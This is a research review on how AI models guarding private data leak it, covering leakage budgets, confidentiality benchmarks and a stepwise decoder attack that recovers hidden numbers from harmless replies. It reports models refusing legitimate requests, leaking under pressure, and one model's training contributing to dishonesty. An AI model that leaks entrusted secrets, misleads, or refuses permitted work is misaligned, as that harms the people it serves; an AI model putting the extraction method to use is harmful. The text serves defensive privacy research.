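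Generated text is hard to protect in this way because each token is chosen separately and the ε values add up. If each token has an ε of 0.1, a reply of 100 tokens has a total of 10, which guarantees very little, as the last row of the table shows. To keep the total at 1, each token could have an ε of only 0.01. The private document could then change the probability of any token by only about 1%, and the reply would be almost the same as if the model had never read it.

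Experiments point the same way, though less clearly. In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) adapted the mixing rule of DP-Fusion, which blends the predictions of a model that has read the private text with predictions made from public material alone. They limited how far each answer could move from the predictions of a larger model that saw only what the user had approved. In two tests, this was only a question about private documents, and in two others it also included selected passages from them. The blend scored lower than the larger model alone in three of the four tests, partly because the model that read the full documents was tiny, with half a billion parameters. When that model was three times as large, the blend beat the larger model in both question-only tests but lost in both tests with passages. It still scored well below a large model with full access in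 all four. True differential privacy would have required a stricter limit, which would probably have lowered the scores further.

### Running leakage budgets

A leakage budget is a cap on how much all released answers together may reveal about a secret. If the answers are all YES or NO, a program outside the model can enforce the cap just by counting them. Richer answers differ in how much they reveal, so the program needs a way to decide how much of the budget each one uses. Three systems from 2026 do this. They protect a user's data from a cloud service, outside recipients or other agents. None serves as a neutral third party, but an intermediary could track leakage in the same way.

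Yuan and colleagues published ADLER in October. A small model on the user's computer reads the private document, while a large cloud model sees only what the user has approved, such as the question. The cloud model proposes up to eight tokens of the answer at a time and sends the probabilities of its 64 most likely candidates for each position. The user's software shifts these probabilities towards what the small model found in the document, then picks each token itself. When its choice differs from the proposal, it sends back the answer so far and the cloud model continues from there.

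The cloud service therefore receives only the approved material and the answer, and Yuan and colleagues proved that, timing aside, the messages reveal nothing else. A common alternative, in which the small model drafts the answer and the cloud model corrects it, does not give this protection. When the researchers hid a random six-digit code in documents and asked for it, the code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions the complete code reached the cloud in a draft that the cloud model then rejected.

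The answer itself can still contain the secret, and the budget is meant to limit that. Let p be the public probabilities for the next token and q the shifted ones. The software charges

Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x)),

which is zero if the document made no difference and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Once the answer has used up its budget, the software stops shifting and follows the public probabilities.

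For a secret with m equally likely values and a budget of β nats, Yuan and colleagues proved that the chance g of guessing it satisfies

g ln(gm) + (1 − g) ln((1 − g) / (1 − 1/m)) ≤ β.

With a six-digit code and a budget of 4 nats, g is at most 0.34, which is a surprisingly weak limit. Four nats are 5.8 bits, and a leak of 5.8 bits in Smith's sense would raise the chance of guessing the code from one in a million to only about one in 18,000. The limit is weaker here because the budget applies to an average, like Shannon's measure, so a system can stay within it by usually revealing nothing and giving away the whole code one time in three.

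Above 13.8 nats, the full information content of a six-digit code, the bound is useless because it allows a 100% chance of guessing the code. Keeping that chance below one in a thousand would require a budget of 0.006 nats. Budgets also add up across answers, so ten answers at 4 nats each have the same guarantee as one answer at 40 nats, which is none for this code. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a single running total for each document.

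The system protected the code better in the test than the proof guarantees. Without a budget, the code appeared in 46 of 48 answers to questions that asked for it. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, it never appeared. At 16 nats, only the experiment supports this result, and zero leaks in 48 answers are compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

The budget sharply reduced usefulness in one kind of task, school mathematics problems in which Yuan and colleagues showed the cloud model placeholders instead of numbers. The small model alone solved 41%, and ADLER without a budget solved 83%, using 72 nats on average. With a budget of 16 nats, ADLER solved 2%, no more than the cloud model could without the numbers. A simpler design solved 69% and used no nats. In that design, the cloud model wrote a program using the placeholders, and the user's computer ran it on the real numbers. On short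 questions about documents, a budget of 16 nats preserved most of ADLER's benefit where there had been any.

*OCELOT* (Xie and Li, June 2026) deals with an assistant that contacts outside services for its user, for example to book a flight. Before a message leaves the user's computer, a local model marks the sensitive pieces and proposes what to do with each one: send it unchanged, make it less precise, replace it with a standard phrase, blank it out or delete it. Xie and Li assume that hostile text may mislead this model, so an ordinary program checks the model's proposal. The program looks up how many bits to count for each piece, adds them up and multiplies the total by 1, 2 or 4, depending on how far the user trusts the recipient.

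In Xie and Li's example, an airline needs the traveller's name, at 1.2 bits, and date of birth, at 1.4 bits. The airline has a weight of 1, so the message uses 2.6 bits of a 4-bit budget. The same message to a recipient with a weight of 2 would use 5.2 bits, so the program would have to make it less precise or block it. The program counts any piece the model failed to label at the highest rate, and normally lets it out only if it is blanked or deleted. When Xie and Li removed this precaution, the measured leak rose from 0.31 to 2.18 bits per task.

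The recorded charges provably never exceed the budget, whatever the local model does, because the program refuses any message that would take the total over the limit. There was no overspending in 22,585 runs. But the proof covers only the recorded charges. A budget of 4 bits limits an attacker to a 16-fold better chance of success only if each charge is at least as large as the real leak, and that has to be measured.

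Xie and Li set the charges by having two models guess secrets from altered messages. Against those models, the charge covered the measured leak in 96.6% of releases. Against two stronger models, it covered 92.1%, although the average shortfall was only 0.06 bits. A better guesser, or one with more background knowledge, could learn more. The charges also depend heavily on what the recipient already knew. The 1.2-bit charge for a name is a placeholder, and someone choosing among a thousand equally likely names would gain about 10 bits by reading the right one.

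The collusion tests support keeping one budget for all recipients. With a shared budget, the chance of identifying the secret still rose as more recipients pooled what they had received, from 1.2% for one recipient to 6.8% for four and 11.9% for eight. But it was much higher in four systems without a cumulative budget, between 34% and 72% when four recipients colluded.

The August system (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026, in *MNC*) restricts messages between agents to options that the application's author has written in advance. An agent that knows why someone is unavailable might have four options: the full reason, an edited summary, a statement that a time is possible, or one selected time. A program discards the options that are insufficient for the task or contain forbidden information, then sends the remaining option with the lowest estimated risk. Each message also carries rules about who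 may receive it, how long it is valid, and whether anyone may forward or store it. When the message text was identical, forbidden reuse succeeded in 99.9% of attempts if nothing enforced such rules and in 0.4% if the program enforced them.

An extended version adds a cumulative budget. It sums how much each message raises an estimated risk score and does not let the total exceed the budget. As in OCELOT, this limit is guaranteed to hold. But the score is not measured in bits, and no theorem connects it to an attacker's chance of guessing anything, so the evidence for this method is entirely experimental.

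Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios on each of three models and had five kinds of attacker, including one that could see refusals and budget decisions, guess private facts. When agents communicated freely, reading their internal messages raised the best attacker's accuracy by 32.6 percentage points over what the public result allowed. Restricting agents to prepared options reduced this gain to 3.5 points, and adding the budget reduced it to 2.6. The budget also lowered the share of tasks completed from 56.7% to 47.3%. In a separate comparison, tightening the budget cap from 1.0 to 0.1 reduced the attacker's gain from 4.8 to 1.2 points but increased the share of runs in which the system declined to answer from 5% to 25%.

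Restricting the messages produced nearly all of the improvement, before any budget applied. A simpler policy that sent only a short receipt reached the same 3.5 points. It makes sense for someone building an intermediary to shorten the list of permitted outputs first, and to add a running budget if people will ask more than once.

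## Telling the model what to keep quiet: how often it discloses anyway

When an assistant has to answer in free text, its outputs can't be limited to a short approved list, so the usual safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, such as "do not share this with B". The instruction makes disclosure less likely, but the secret is still in the context window, and the model can draw on it for every token it writes. How much the instruction helps has to be measured, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 did this for models that guard a database, speak for someone in a group chat or negotiate. None of the experiments involved instructions planted in a document, though in some a user lied about their permissions or kept pressing.

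### What counts as an improper disclosure

Most of these tests rest on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, sharing information is proper when it follows the norms of the setting. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) explains that those norms depend on the roles and relationships of the people involved, so the same fact may be fine to tell one person and wrong to tell another. For example, an employee can properly tell her manager about an illness to arrange lighter work, but an assistant that repeats it to the whole team violates those norms.

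A tester who uses this theory writes a scenario with a fairly clear norm and counts how often the model breaks it, so the score depends on the tester's view of the norm. People who share secrets through an AI intermediary can avoid uncertainty about the norm by writing down who may learn what.

Confidentiality is harder to maintain in a group because each private fact must be appropriate to share with each recipient who receives it. With N recipients and K private facts, the assistant has N × K combinations to get right. If it knows five private facts and posts to 19 colleagues, that makes 95 combinations, and one careless message reaches all 19 at once.

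### Why models lose track of who may know what

Chat software merges everyone's messages into one user's turn, and Yang and colleagues show that the training objectives are also designed for a single user. Fine-tuning trains the model to give one best reply to a conversation, and preference training rates each reply with a single number. Neither separates what is good for one user from what is good for another. A chat format could give each user a separate role, but none of the interfaces they tested did. They tried three ways of marking the speaker within the merged turn, including explicit tags, and found little difference in how well models kept secrets.

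The meeting-scheduling test shows that keeping track of people is difficult in itself. With the same calendars and constraints, four models found a valid time 15 to 32 percentage points more often when a single organiser answered for all the participants than when the participants answered for themselves.

### Guarding a database

In the salary-database test from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Muses-Bench, simulated users question the model for up to ten rounds. Those without permission may claim to have it, apply pressure or play a role. The privacy score falls when an unauthorised user obtains protected content, and the utility score falls when an authorised user doesn't get what they asked for. These are six of the 26 models:

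| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

The two GPT models kept almost everything secret, but they also failed about four in ten legitimate requests. GLM-5.3 came much closer to both keeping secrets and fulfilling legitimate requests, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

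Models differed widely in how much their privacy scores fell over a conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.6 to 77.8. A single-question test would have made both look nearly perfect. GPT-5.2 scored 100 in every round, although zero leaks in 216 conversations is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1.4%.

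The scores also understate the risk because they average over users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a final score of 77.8 but leaked at least once in 36% of conversations. Gemini 3 Pro leaked in only 1.9%, but even at that rate, a secret is more likely than not to leak within 37 conversations, assuming the risk in each is independent.

The single-user assumption does not explain all of this. Yang and colleagues reran the test on four models with the attacker as the only user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, as one would expect if extra users confuse the model, but the other three did worse. GPT-5.2's privacy score dropped from 100 to 68, while its utility for authorised users rose from 60 to 99.5. Its perfect privacy score with other users present seems to owe a good deal to general caution, which largely disappeared when there was only one user.

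### Speaking for someone in a group chat

In MuPPET, the model speaks for one member of a 20-person team. Its notes contain that person's practical preferences and something sensitive about them, such as a health condition, family duties or immigration status. Each of the 562 conversations ends with a colleague's ordinary question, perhaps about travel or workload. A good answer uses the preference ("she would rather not travel in March") and leaves out the reason. A second model judges whether the answer reveals the private fact, directly or by strong implication.

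Ruzzetti and colleagues compared models' private replies to one colleague with their replies to the group, using prompts that named who must not learn the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 disclosed it in 14.22% of private replies and 26.71% of group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 9.88% and 23.46%. Of the seven models, only Llama 3.1 8B did not disclose the information more often in group replies, and it leaked in over 60% of replies of both kinds.

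Separate runs replaced the note about who must not be told with one of two general privacy prompts. One was a strict instruction to respect privacy norms. The other, PrivacyChecker, made the model work through the privacy decision in explicit steps.

| Model | No privacy prompt: leaks / useful answers | Strict instruction | Stepwise check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% / 82% | 9% / 66% | 13% / 72% |
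| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% / 75% | 9% / 66% | 18% / 74% |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% / 81% | 51% / 77% | 31% / 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% / 67% | 54% / 64% | 22% / 50% |

A well-chosen instruction cut GPT-5.5's leaks by four fifths, but it also lost one in five useful answers. About one reply in eleven still leaked, and the instruction hardly affected the smallest model. That matters for anyone who plans to run a small model on their own computer to keep data from an outside operator, because such a model is more likely to disclose it to the other participants.

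To find out why models leaked, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked them simpler questions about 200 of the same conversations: who is present, who already knows the fact, and whether it would be right to share it. The small Llama models often failed to identify who was in the chat. The strongest models mostly either misjudged what was appropriate for the group as a whole or answered every question correctly and disclosed the secret anyway. A model that can state the rule may still break it during a task, so asking it whether it understands the agreement is a poor test.

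### Negotiating with other agents

A secret is harder to leave out when it is the reason for one's position. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 negotiations among three to seven agents in which private facts affect what each side can accept. In one, a commissioner needs a power agreement quickly because of a secret data centre covered by a non-disclosure agreement. GPT-5, playing the commissioner's agent, told a power company that it was in a hurry because of a new mega project.

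The researchers ran every negotiation with and without an instruction that named the facts to protect and the penalty for disclosing them. GPT-5 judged from the transcript whether each fact could be fully or partly inferred. The instruction reduced GPT-5's own leakage from 35.1% of private facts to 25.0%. (The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as the rate with the instruction, but the detailed results give it as the rate without.) Leakage fell by only 4 to 7 points for the other four models, for example from 56.0% to 50.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 35.7% to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.1.

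Most of these leaks were hints. With the instruction, GPT-5 fully disclosed 5% of the facts and partly disclosed another 20%. A hint can be enough for a skilled opponent, and [secrets that a reader can infer from text that never states them] are harder to detect than quotations. Withholding facts also had a drawback, since models that satisfied more of the task's requirements tended to leak more. Even without the instruction, agents agreed on a deal in at most 13.5% of negotiations.

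A model may disclose more when it is told that the recipient is another AI. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave four models the same personal records and data policy and changed one sentence, which described the recipient as either a human user or an AI agent. In plain text, the models leaked protected data in 83.3% of replies to humans and 94.8% of replies to agents. When they had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, the rates were almost equal, at 82.6% and 83.1%.

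The rates are high because the requests were designed to extract data. In a run without that pressure, 12% of replies leaked data. The models also date from 2024, and a controlled follow-up did not confirm the effect on Llama 3.3. In another follow-up, GPT-4o disclosed an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary person, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, so the model may disclose more in any technical setting, not only to agents. Testers should therefore describe the recipient exactly as the real system will.

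### What the reasoning gives away

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and software often hides that text from the user. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made final answers more cautious but put more private data into the reasoning itself. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that asking six older models for visible step-by-step reasoning increased disclosure in all of them, although the study's prompts requested the personal data outright.

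Newer models also leak protected data in their reasoning. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) covers four model families and reports that in 3% to 49% of complete replies, protected data appeared only in the reasoning. When the testers turned on reasoning in Qwen3 8B, the share of final answers with a leak fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies had a leak in either the reasoning or the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers, but half its replies exposed them once the reasoning was counted. The smaller Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced records in up to 32% of replies to questions unrelated to personal data.

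Telling the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference. Most of them also reasoned in English about German, French or Italian records, so a filter that searches for the original wording would miss the translated copies.

A model that has to judge whether two research plans overlap needs to think about both, so we should expect its reasoning to contain details of each. The practical remedy is to control who can read that reasoning. The system should treat it as secret data, keep it out of logs and messages to other agents, and delete it after the run. Hiding it on the screen is not enough if the operator or another participant can open the log.

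### Training agents for loyalty

When each party sends its own agent, each agent should serve the party it represents (its principal), even while talking politely to others. In 2026, two groups tried to train models to do this.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, June 2026) uses a test called PrincipalBench, which counts a failure when an agent reveals a secret, gives in to pressure or refuses a legitimate request from its own principal. In one scenario, an agent selling a used car must not reveal the seller's minimum price. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that act for a principal.

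They began with a prompt of seven rules, some of which are good advice. For instance, "I can't discuss that" is safer than "I can't share their medical history", which confirms that there is one. An agent should also keep its offers strictly inside the principal's limit. But the rules made no significant difference on average for the nine models that failed on fewer than one item in five without them. Three other models, including GPT-5, failed on more than half the items without the rules, mainly by refusing their own principal, and the rules made them refuse more.

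Next, Li and Shi tried to train the behaviour into a smaller model, Qwen3 8B. The small model wrote replies, a larger model with the seven rules in its prompt gave its own probabilities for each next token, and training moved the small model's probabilities towards them. Average failures fell from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108. But a second judge found almost no change, from 42.6 to 41.4, and a search for the secret facts themselves found only a small, statistically insignificant reduction. Further rounds of training mostly replaced leaks with refusals or refusals with leaks. Li and Shi concluded that this trade-off is structural.

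The September results cast doubt on that conclusion. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained against a simulated opponent. The agent writes several replies to the same message. For each one, a second model that has never seen the secrets tries to reconstruct them from the conversation and the reply. A judge then scores the reply

R = U − 0.5 L,  L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where U is progress on the task from 0 to 1, sᵢ is how fully the opponent recovered secret i, and wᵢ is the secret's importance from 1 to 3. Training strengthens the replies that score above the average of their group. The opponent's guessing turned out to be essential: when the researchers removed it and compared replies directly with the list of secrets, leakage ended up 22.6 percentage points higher.

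| Model | Leakage (%) | Task utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0, after training 5.6 | 58.1, after training 62.8 |
| Marin 8B | 56.6, after training 13.0 | 51.5, after training 62.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.7, after training 19.0 | 52.5, after training 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without this training | 11.3 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 19.3 | 65.0 |

Leakage fell and usefulness rose in all three trained models. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B against an opponent not used in their training, and both kept more than four fifths of their reduction in leakage. On PrincipalBench, training mainly reduced Qwen3 4B's refusals of legitimate requests, from 41.7% to 11.1%, while its leakage rate fell only slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%. So training can sharply reduce refusals without increasing leaks, which Li and Shi's methods did not achieve.

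The leakage and utility figures in the table come from single replies, so they don't show whether a trained model would keep secrets over ten rounds, where the Muses-Bench models got worse. The figures also depend on how hard the opponent tries. Huang and colleagues let it guess four times with different amounts of randomness, and the pooled guesses recovered 26% to 39% more secrets than any single guess. The remaining leaks often occurred when an agent made a proper request but added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for.

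Loyalty can also have side effects. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.7, whose training for business skills and robustness against hostile agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Huang and colleagues checked for dishonesty and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of replies, about as many as before training. A neutral intermediary shouldn't be loyal to one side, so it would need training to protect every participant's secrets from the others, which neither group attempted.

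### Withholding the data instead

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) moves decisions about access from the model to a harness, the ordinary software around it. The harness uses the written policy to determine what each user may see, then makes a separate model call for each user, containing only that user's messages, the shared material and the data they are entitled to. A final program searches every reply for protected strings and replaces the reply with a refusal if it contains one the user may not see.

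When each user had a separate model call, all four models that Fan and colleagues tried reached a perfect privacy score on the Muses-Bench access-control test, and none became less useful. With a DeepSeek model, privacy rose from 0.926 to 1.000 and utility from 0.597 to 0.989. The share of legitimate requests that a GPT model served rose from 26% to 59%. Separate calls help because the model no longer has to work out which of several people deserves an answer, and an attacker's messages never enter another user's conversation. The drawback is that the system has to run the model once per user.

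The perfect score is less impressive than it seems because the scoring and the final program check for the same strings, so a paraphrase would pass both. Before that program ran, 6.8% of the DeepSeek cases contained a leak. The model could hardly have copied records it never received, so the filtering probably let some through, unless users had typed the protected strings themselves.

*AIM* (2026) applies the same idea to an assistant's long-term memory. It classifies each memory as private or public, and its search index returns private memories only to their owner. Confidentiality then depends on correct classification, because anyone can retrieve a private memory that the system has marked public.

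The advantage of withholding follows from how a model writes. Let x be the secret and c everything in the context window. If x is not in the window, the probability of any reply y is

P(y | c, x) = P(y | c),

so the reply can reveal nothing about x that c did not already reveal. This remains true however long the user presses, however the model reasons and even if someone has tampered with it. An instruction gives no such equality. It lowers the chance of disclosure by an amount that varies with the model, the audience and the length of the conversation, and every further attempt gives the secret another chance to escape.

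The equality holds only if no tool can fetch x for the model, x was not in its training data, and c contains no clues to x. The software that selects the data must also correctly identify who is asking. These conditions are easier to check than a model's discretion, and labels attached to the data let ordinary code enforce them.

It is easy to withhold a secret from the model when the task needs only a consequence of it. The assistant in a group chat can do its job with "no travel in March" and without the diagnosis, so its owner should store the preference without the reason. Withholding is impossible when the task is to compare two secrets, because some call to the model must contain both. That call should output only a constrained verdict. If the participants then want to discuss the result, each should use a separate call that contains only the verdict and their own data.

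## Detecting traces of a secret in answers that never state it

Even when a model doesn't state a secret, having the secret in its context window can change how it words its reply. Someone who knows how the model usually writes can sometimes infer the secret from the wording. A filter that searches the reply for the secret won't detect these traces, and a careful reader may miss them too.

### How a secret changes the odds of other words

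Each token a model generates depends on the whole context window, so a secret there can shift the odds of ordinary words even when the request is unrelated to the secret. Suppose a model holds either secret A or secret B, and begins 53% of its replies with "Certainly" if it holds A and 47% if it holds B. An observer learns almost nothing from one reply. But an observer who collects 1,001 replies, and guesses A if most of them begin with "Certainly" and B otherwise, will be right about 97% of the time.

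Researchers first described the effect in prompts that contained no secrets. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, called it semantic leakage and measured it in 13 models. An irrelevant detail in the prompt, such as someone's favourite colour, influenced what the model wrote about something else. *Guilt by Association* (2026) reports that this happens even when the detail belongs to a different person. For example, mentioning that Henry likes koalas can affect the model's answer about Michael's favourite food. One participant's data could therefore influence what an intermediary writes about another.

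A model's next-token probabilities reveal even more than its words. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that someone who sees these probabilities can reconstruct much of the hidden text before them. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recovered hidden system messages more accurately by combining the probabilities from several generation steps. Some services offer these probabilities to customers, but an intermediary should never release them. Even if it withholds them, someone who can repeat a query often enough can estimate them from the text of the answers.

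### The guessing game

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, turned this effect into an attack that needs only text. They describe it as a game about a yes/no property of the context window, such as whether it contains a record of a pregnancy. The bit b is 1 if the property holds and 0 otherwise.

1. The attacker gets access to the same public model that the victim's system uses.
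2. The attacker gives this model instructions to keep a secret, inserts secrets of the attacker's own choosing, and sends it ordinary requests. Since the attacker chose the secrets, the correct value of b is known for every reply.
3. From these replies the attacker estimates P(r | p, b), the probability of reply r to request p for each value of b.
4. The attacker sends k ordinary requests p₁, …, pₖ to the victim's system, which holds the real secret, and receives the replies r₁, …, rₖ.
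5. For each value of b, the attacker calculates

L(b) = P(r₁ | p₁, b) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, b)

and guesses the value with the larger result.

Nobody can list the probability of every possible reply, so in step 3 the attacker trains a small language model, the decoder, to predict the secret from the text. For a secret number, the decoder chooses among ten values for each digit rather than between yes and no.

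The attacker does all the practice on their own account, where only the model's provider could notice it. The victim's system receives a few harmless requests, which would look like normal use in a log.

### What the attack recovered from eight models

Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a random number of one, two, four or eight digits and told them never to reveal, hint at or encode it. In a separate check, the models refused all 160 direct attempts to extract a secret. The researchers then sent 18 kinds of ordinary requests, such as for a list of random numbers, a recipe or a quiz, and trained decoders on the replies.

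The decoders identified one-digit secrets perfectly on six of the eight models. They recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, they got the whole number right in 82% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. With eight-digit secrets, the best result was on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they got 41% of individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance.

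Fairoze and colleagues report that two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did not leak above chance at four digits or more. This seems to slightly overstate Grok 4.1 Fast's resistance, because they also found that the decoders got the first digit of an eight-digit secret right more than 30% of the time on every model except GPT-5.4 nano.

The 82% came from asking in stages. The attacker requests a hundred random four-digit numbers and uses the reply to decode the secret's first digit, say 7. The attacker then requests a hundred numbers that start with 7, which helps reveal the second digit. By the last stage only ten numbers fit the request, so each should appear about ten times, and a number that the model avoids is easy to spot. Compared with the simpler method, asking in stages raised the success rate from 44% to 82% on Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered it from 44% to 23% on Gemini 3.1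 Pro.

These results make the attacker look somewhat more capable than it is, because the researchers report the request and decoder that worked best for each model and length. The two-digit results are also less surprising than they seem, since there are only a hundred such secrets and the attacker can practise on all of them. In the staged test, however, the decoder had to identify four-digit numbers that the attacker had not practised on.

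Requests for lists and tables of numbers leaked the most, while requests for creative writing and conversation leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. But a further test used a one-digit secret with 178 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and removed every digit from the replies before decoding. A decoder that compared the meaning of the texts still identified Claude Opus 4.6's secret in 61% of 80 test cases, and one that used only the length of the replies identified GPT-5.4's in 41%. Random guessing would have succeeded 10% of the time, so deleting digits from the output would not have stopped the leak.

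The practice phase of the staged attack on Claude Opus 4.6 took 200,000 queries and cost about $5,000. It cost $7.26 for two-digit secrets on the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The attacker pays this once per model and can then use the decoder against any number of people whose systems run on that model.

### How avoiding a number reveals it

Fairoze and colleagues attribute most of this to suppression, a model's tendency to avoid writing the value it must protect. Suppose the secret is 42, the model never writes it, and an attacker asks for random numbers from 00 to 99. In a list of 20, about 81 of the other 99 numbers will also be missing by chance, so the attacker can't pick out 42. In a list of 500, each harmless number has only a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of being missing, so on average fewer than one will be missing besides 42. After 1,000 numbers, 42 will almost always be the only one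 missing.

Real models produce some numbers more often than others even when they have no secret, so the attacker has to learn the usual pattern first.

To measure suppression, the researchers count how often a model writes the secret among all the N-digit numbers it produces, and calculate

S = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ.

S is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if it writes it as often as chance predicts. If the secret were 42 and it appeared twice in 500 numbers instead of the expected five times, S would be 0.6.

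Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more (rank correlation 0.95). When the researchers put several other numbers of the same length into the context window, the decoders could recover only the protected one. But suppression does not fully explain the leakage. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower suppression score than GPT-5.4 (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more, and avoiding a number cannot directly account for what the decoders learned from text without digits.

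Something similar happens with words. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked a small open model to describe various scenes. It mentioned a concept in 10% of descriptions when the prompt did not name it, and in none when the prompt forbade it. The zero may be partly due to their method, because they excluded replies that broke the ban from some analyses. Even so, the rest of the text moved slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, the model often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

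### Why a stricter instruction can make the leak worse

If avoidance reveals the secret, a more forceful instruction could increase the leak. Fairoze and colleagues tested this with two-digit secrets and five wordings of the instruction. The figures are the share of digits the decoder got right, where random guessing would get 10%.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
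| Long formal confidentiality policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Strict rule, followed by the secret | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| Standard instruction | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| "Keep it private" | 5% | 17% | 69% |
| One line in a file of personal notes | 4% | 8% | 66% |

On Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, leakage rose steeply as the instruction became more forceful, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under all five wordings. The low figures for casual wordings may understate leakage, because the decoder was trained only on the standard instruction and one trained on the casual wordings might succeed. The test also used only ten secrets. But casual wording produced almost no suppression on Claude Opus 4.6, which fits the explanation.

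Strict instructions are still useful. In Ruzzetti and colleagues' group chats, a strict instruction greatly reduced GPT-5.5's outright disclosures, which reveal the secret without a decoder. It makes more sense to keep the strict instruction and limit the traces by other means, such as a short list of permitted outputs.

Better training does not seem to help either. Fairoze and colleagues examined four training stages of the open model OLMo 3 32B Think. A two-digit secret starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty. After the decoder read the replies, 2.91 bits remained for the model before any instruction training and 1.37 bits for the finished model. The finished model revealed more, probably because it follows instructions more closely and so avoids the protected value more consistently.

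### Secret words in stories and jokes

Numbers are an artificial kind of secret, and the attack on them needs a specially trained decoder. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, used words as secrets and ordinary language models as guessers, without training them on examples. They gave each of seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A guesser then read two stories by the same model and chose the one written with a particular word as the secret. Random guessing would be right half the time.

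No story contained its secret word. But when Claude Opus 4.6's secret word was "lighthouse", it wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and the guesser got the word on the first try. In a second version, the prompt told the writer to avoid any theme, image or word connected with the secret.

| Writer | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid everything connected with it | The same guesses, reversed |
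|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 74% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 91% |

A score far below 50% is as informative as one far above it, because an observer who knows the guesses are usually wrong can reverse them. When it had to hide "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a furious man who smashes plates and drives too fast. For four of the seven models, including GPT-5.4, the stronger instruction moved the score further from 50%, making the stories easier to tell apart.

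The stronger instruction did help against readers who had to name the word without a list of candidates. With up to 20 guesses per story, they found the exact word in 45 of 210 trials under the milder instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. The better instruction therefore depends on whether the adversary already has a shortlist, as a rival company often would.

A model can reveal a secret by what it leaves out. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to avoid its secret word, it set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the word was, unless the word was "lighthouse". Then it wrote about a hospital waiting room, so anyone familiar with the other stories could have guessed the word.

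Holtzman and West overstate how precise their figures are. Each score in the first column comes from up to 420 comparisons, but these reuse the same 15 stories in different pairs, and the significance tests treat every comparison as independent. A few unusual stories could therefore shift a model's score considerably. The main finding is more reliable than any single figure, because five models scored well above 50%, and the four that the researchers retested with two other word lists did so again.

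Short jokes gave scores between 46% and 55%, which Holtzman and West describe as no leakage. Models tend to tell the same few jokes whatever the secret is, so the choice of joke carries little information. However, Claude Opus 4.6 told a joke about a library in all 15 trials without a secret, but told one about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Someone who knew this could tell from the atoms joke that the prompt probably contained a secret, though not which one. A choice between two stock jokes can carry up to one bit, just as a choice between YES and NO can.

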